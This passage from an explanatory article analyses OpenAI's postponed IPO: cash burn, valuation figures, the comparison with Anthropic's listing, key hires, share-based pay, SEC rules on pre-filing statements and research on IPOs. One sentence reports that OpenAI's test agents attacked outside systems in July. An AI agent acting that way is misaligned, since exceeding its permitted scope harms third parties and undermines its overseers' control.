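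On 11 September, Altman ruled out an OpenAI IPO in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety," he told Fortune, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI companies were moving quickly and irresponsibly. Altman said OpenAI still had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could work together. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether it was easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present concerns.

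That suspicion is reasonable. Reports of the delay in June had mentioned price, and OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion from private investors in the same month as the interview. Anthropic, the company Coxon had left, went public ten weeks later. Altman may still have meant what he said. OpenAI's own test agents had attacked outside systems in July, and a company that lists soon after such an incident would probably have to describe it in its prospectus.

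In early November, Brockman said at a Wall Street Journal conference that OpenAI expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). The latest report, from the Financial Times on 1 December, puts the IPO in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). OpenAI has not announced a month or published its S-1.

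### What were investors weighing?

OpenAI's revenue is growing fast, but its cash burn, the amount by which the cash it spends exceeds the cash it takes in, is growing faster. On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put the figure for 2026 about 80% above the company's forecast. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and had expected to burn $25 billion in 2026. It burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but spending then rose sharply.

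Most of the money goes to computing and hardware. Earlier in the year, OpenAI estimated that its computing contracts would cost about $750 billion through 2030. It is also developing its own AI chip, code-named Jalapeno, and a consumer device.

OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026, about 16% more than it had forecast, and $105 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure is roughly what it would reach if recent growth continued. Revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter, and OpenAI expects nearly $13 billion in the fourth. If revenue then grew by 30% in every quarter of 2027, it would total about $105 billion for the year. But companies this large seldom keep up such a pace, and the forecast leaves little room for a bad quarter.

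Investors also had trouble trusting OpenAI's figures. Start-ups often quote "annualised" revenue, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. Landymore adds that investors were frustrated by how little they could see of the underlying accounts. A public S-1, with audited accounts, would address that complaint better than any hire could.

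OpenAI is in no danger of running out of money soon. It had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, enough for about two years at the expected rate of cash burn. In a July presentation, the company forecast a total cash outflow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). If that forecast still holds, about $190 billion of the outflow will come after 2027, and OpenAI will need a great deal of outside money. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. It can therefore delay an IPO by some months, but probably not by several years.

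OpenAI gave the Financial Times a more positive account. It said its annualised revenue had grown more than 70% in the third quarter and the portion from businesses had doubled. It also said 1.2 billion people used its products every week, nearly 100 million of them as paying customers (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

### $730 billion, $852 billion or $1.25 trillion?

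Reports from the first half of 2026 value OpenAI at either $730 billion or $852 billion, and both figures come from the same funding round. Investors in the round, which OpenAI completed in March, committed $122 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The "pre-money" valuation is what the investors agreed the company was worth without their money, and the "post-money" valuation includes it:

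$$\$730\text{ billion}+\$122\text{ billion}=\$852\text{ billion}$$

The post-money figure determines how much of the company an investor gets. Someone who put in $1 billion received 1/852 of OpenAI, or about 0.12%. The post-money figure is also the right one to compare with a later price, because it includes the cash raised.

In September OpenAI began looking for another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but in late October it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion. The lead investors were Coatue, an American investment firm, and investors from the United Arab Emirates. People familiar with the plan called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). Days later, some investors reduced their commitments as AI shares fell, and OpenAI cut its fundraising target to $20 billion (Dina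 (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

The round was still open in early December. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion, while a November CNBC report, relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), gave $15 billion. A financial adviser said that no wealthy client had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. Accounts also differ on whether the $1.25 trillion valuation includes the new money. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), on the hedge-fund site HedgeCo, says it does, while 杨 says it does not. The difference is less than 2%, because the round's target is at most $20 billion.

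### Anthropic got there first

Anthropic announced its IPO plans a week before OpenAI did, and it carried them out. On 18 November it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. The company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The sale raised $81.3 billion, breaking SpaceX's June record of $75 billion. The shares rose on their first day of trading (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

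Anthropic's IPO price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in its last private round in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). But people had at first expected $2 trillion, and by early December the market valued the company at $1.4 trillion. Faisal cites the Financial Times' view that this shortfall made it harder for OpenAI to defend a similar price.

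| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | nearly $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | about $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Valuation in the spring | $852 billion (March) | $965 billion (May) |
| Valuation in early December | $1.25 trillion (private round, still open) | $1.4 trillion (stock market) |

Both companies' revenue grew roughly 50% in the third quarter from the previous one. But investors were valuing Anthropic at $1.4 trillion, about 21 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, while OpenAI was seeking $1.25 trillion, or 31 times. At Anthropic's multiple, OpenAI would be worth about $820 billion, less than its March valuation and well below Altman's reported minimum of $1 trillion. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". Two investors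 thought OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless investor sentiment improved.

### Could the hires have changed investors' minds?

Shazeer could strengthen OpenAI's pitch about its research, but investors in the autumn were not complaining about the research. OpenAI's models were producing one famous mathematical result after another, yet the company struggled to fill a funding round it had already cut by a third. Shazeer's name as the new head of architecture was unlikely to win over investors whom those results had not persuaded.

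Shazeer could help more with costs. OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on computing by 2030, so a design that did the same work with 1% less computing could be worth up to $7.5 billion, almost three times what Google paid in the Character.AI deal. Much of this money is already under contract, so OpenAI would have to use the spare capacity to serve more paying customers, which should be possible while it is short of computing. But a model that Shazeer helped design from the beginning is unlikely before 2027, so any benefit will probably come too late to appear in the accounts OpenAI first shows to public investors.

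Hiring Ball might have made investors less worried that the government would damage OpenAI's business. The risk was real, since the government had kept models from both OpenAI and Anthropic off the market for a time in June. But Anthropic completed the largest IPO in history in November despite its disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. Investors evidently tolerated a bad relationship with the administration when revenue was high and losses were small, so it seems unlikely that a slightly better or worse relationship decided OpenAI's IPO date.

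Investors did worry about regulation in November, but for another reason. Landymore reports that AI shares fell partly because the Democrats had swept the midterm elections and might bring in stricter rules. Ball, a former Trump official, is not the obvious person to reassure investors about this, although his criticism of the administration may give him some credibility with Democrats. Of the reasons Altman gave in September, cooperation between labs and governments is closest to Ball's job, but his team has yet to do much in public to meet that condition.

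The hires also add the risk of depending on a few key people. SEC rules require an S-1 to discuss the material factors that make the shares risky, and technology companies routinely include this one. The fall in Alphabet's shares in June, after Shazeer and John Jumper announced their departures, may partly reflect it. OpenAI now faces the same risk, because Shazeer could leave for a competitor just as easily. His departure would do more harm the more OpenAI emphasizes him in its pitch to investors.

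Investors may not learn how much OpenAI pays Shazeer. An S-1 for a company of OpenAI's size lists the pay of the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executive officers. Shazeer is head of architecture research and reports to the chief research officer, so he may not count as an executive officer, however much he earns.

### Shares as a recruiting tool

Start-ups pay employees partly in shares, which are hard to sell while the company is private. An upcoming IPO makes those shares more attractive because employees will soon be able to sell them on an exchange, possibly at a higher price.

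Suppose a company has 8 billion shares and is valued at $800 billion, so each share is worth $100. It promises a recruit 400,000 shares, worth $40 million, and hands over a quarter of them each year. Before it goes public, it sells 400 million new shares to raise money, bringing the total to 8.4 billion.

- If it lists at $1.26 trillion, a share is worth $150 and the whole grant $60 million. The valuation has risen by 57.5%, but the grant has gained only 50% because the company is now divided into more shares.
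- If it lists at $630 billion, a share is worth $75 and the grant $30 million.

Options are riskier. With the right to buy 400,000 shares at $100 each, the recruit would gain $20 million in the good case and nothing in the bad one. Staff also usually have to wait about six months after an IPO before they can sell. If the price falls from $150 to $120 in that time, the first year's 100,000 shares fall in value from $15 million to $12 million.

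This makes the starting price important. Ignoring new shares, a researcher who joined OpenAI in June on terms based on the $852 billion valuation would gain 17% if the company listed at $1 trillion, while one who joined in November at $1.25 trillion would lose 20%. June was therefore a good time to join, and Altman's refusal to list below $1 trillion also protected people who had joined at the March price. Nobody has published whether Shazeer received a grant or, if he did, what valuation it was based on.

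Even with the delay, OpenAI's staff have a way to sell their shares. The company has let them sell to private investors before, most notably in October 2025, when they sold $6.6 billion worth at a valuation of $500 billion. But Anthropic can now offer recruits shares with a daily public price, which OpenAI can't. OpenAI also has to watch the cost of paying staff in shares, which is included in its operating loss of $13.5 billion. Such pay uses no cash but leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

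Ball has given intellectual reasons for joining and has not mentioned shares. If he holds any, as many people at OpenAI do, he has a personal financial stake in the rules he writes about.

### What may OpenAI and its staff say before a listing?

American securities law is designed to make investors rely on the prospectus, the part of the S-1 meant for buyers, rather than on publicity. Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933 forbids a company to offer its shares to the public before filing a registration statement. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, so an interview or a blog post that stirs up interest in the shares can count, even if nobody mentions a sale. Lawyers call a violation "gun-jumping".

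A confidential draft does not count as a filing for this purpose, so OpenAI is still in the strictest period. It has several exceptions to work with:

- **Rule 135** covers the notice of 8 June, and would also have let OpenAI give a rough date.
- **Rule 163B** lets it sound out large institutional investors in private.
- **Rule 163A** protects what a company says more than 30 days before the public filing, as long as it does not mention the offering and takes reasonable steps to stop the statement spreading during those last 30 days.
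- **Rule 169** protects the ordinary factual information that a company regularly gives its customers, such as the announcement of a new product. It does not cover forecasts.

After the public filing, executives may promote the shares in person, but written offers must follow the rules for a prospectus. Sales can begin only after the SEC declares the registration effective.

If a company breaks these rules, the SEC can delay its IPO, and buyers may be able to demand their money back for up to a year. In 2004 Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO. Google put the whole interview into its prospectus and warned that it might have to buy back shares. Salesforce postponed its IPO the same year after The New York Times ran a profile of its chief executive.

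Ball's arrangement is unusual in this setting because nobody at OpenAI approves what he writes in his newsletter or on X. Under the SEC's exceptions, a statement is made on a company's behalf if the company or its representative approves it beforehand. Ball's independence therefore makes it easier for OpenAI to argue that his posts are not its own, but if the SEC decided that they were, the company could not rely on those exceptions. That argument is harder to make about his essays on OpenAI's website, because the company publishes them, and a note saying that the views are his own might not be enough.

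In practice, what Ball writes about matters more than the arrangement. A post predicting that OpenAI's revenue will triple might look like an offer of shares, especially in the month before the filing, but an essay on whether rulers will still need soldiers hardly would. Ball seldom writes about the company's business, so he should be able to keep publishing if he avoids its finances, customers and share price. Altman and Brockman are a bigger worry for OpenAI's lawyers because they give long interviews about the company and its products.

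If Ball wrote that OpenAI's safety procedures were weak while the prospectus described them as strong, shareholders who later lost money could quote him in court. Under Section 11 of the same law, a company is liable for material errors in its registration statement even if they were honest mistakes. OpenAI's lawyers would have a good reason to ask Ball to keep quiet, but his agreement with the company gives him a good reason to refuse. Nobody has reported such a conflict. It would be most likely in the months around the public filing, which may begin early in 2027.

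### What have studies of IPOs found?

Researchers have found that good managers and well-known connections can help a company go public. In *Management Quality, Certification, and Initial Public Offerings* (2005), Chemmanur and Paeglis studied roughly a thousand American companies that listed in the mid-1990s. They used each company's prospectus to record details of its management team, such as the team's size, how many members had an MBA and how many had been executives elsewhere. They then compared these details with the results of the IPO, allowing for other differences between the companies.

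Companies with stronger teams tended to attract more institutional investors and better-known banks, and to raise more money. They also had less "underpricing", the rise in the share price on the first day of trading, which the company misses because it has already sold its shares. In an IPO as large as Anthropic's, each percentage point of underpricing is worth about $800 million. Chemmanur and Paeglis argued that investors more readily believe what capable and reputable managers tell them about a company.

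For *Stacking the Deck* (2006), Higgins and Gulati traced the careers of more than 3,000 executives at young biotechnology companies that had gone public. The executives' former employers and roles were related to the support their companies won from investors. A biotechnology start-up may be years away from selling a drug, so investors have little else to judge it by. Hiring someone who held a senior job at a large drug company is at least a sign that a knowledgeable person thinks the start-up is worth joining.

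These findings favour hiring someone like Shazeer, but they probably exaggerate the benefit for OpenAI because they come from companies that most investors had barely heard of. *Interorganizational Endorsements and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Ventures* (Stuart, Hoang and Hybels, 1999) found that biotechnology start-ups with prominent partners and investors went public faster and at higher valuations. Its explanation is that outsiders are uncertain about young companies and so judge them by their associates. OpenAI's investors have less need of a famous hire as evidence that the company is serious, because they can already see that more than a billion people use its products every week and that its revenue is $10 billion a quarter.

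The studies also measured management teams, usually the executives named in the prospectus. Shazeer and Ball each report to a senior executive and may not be named there. Good companies also attract good managers, which may explain part of the link. Shazeer, for example, joined a lab whose models were already ahead of Google's.

In *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?* (2009), Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg followed 50 venture-backed companies from their early business plans to their IPOs and beyond. The companies almost always stayed in the same line of business, but many of their managers left. The study concluded that investors choosing between start-ups should, at the margin, give more weight to the business than to the people. It covers only companies that reached an IPO, so it cannot show how many others failed because of bad managers. But investors in OpenAI seem to have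 reached a similar view in the autumn of 2026, when they asked about its cash burn and compared its accounts with Anthropic's.
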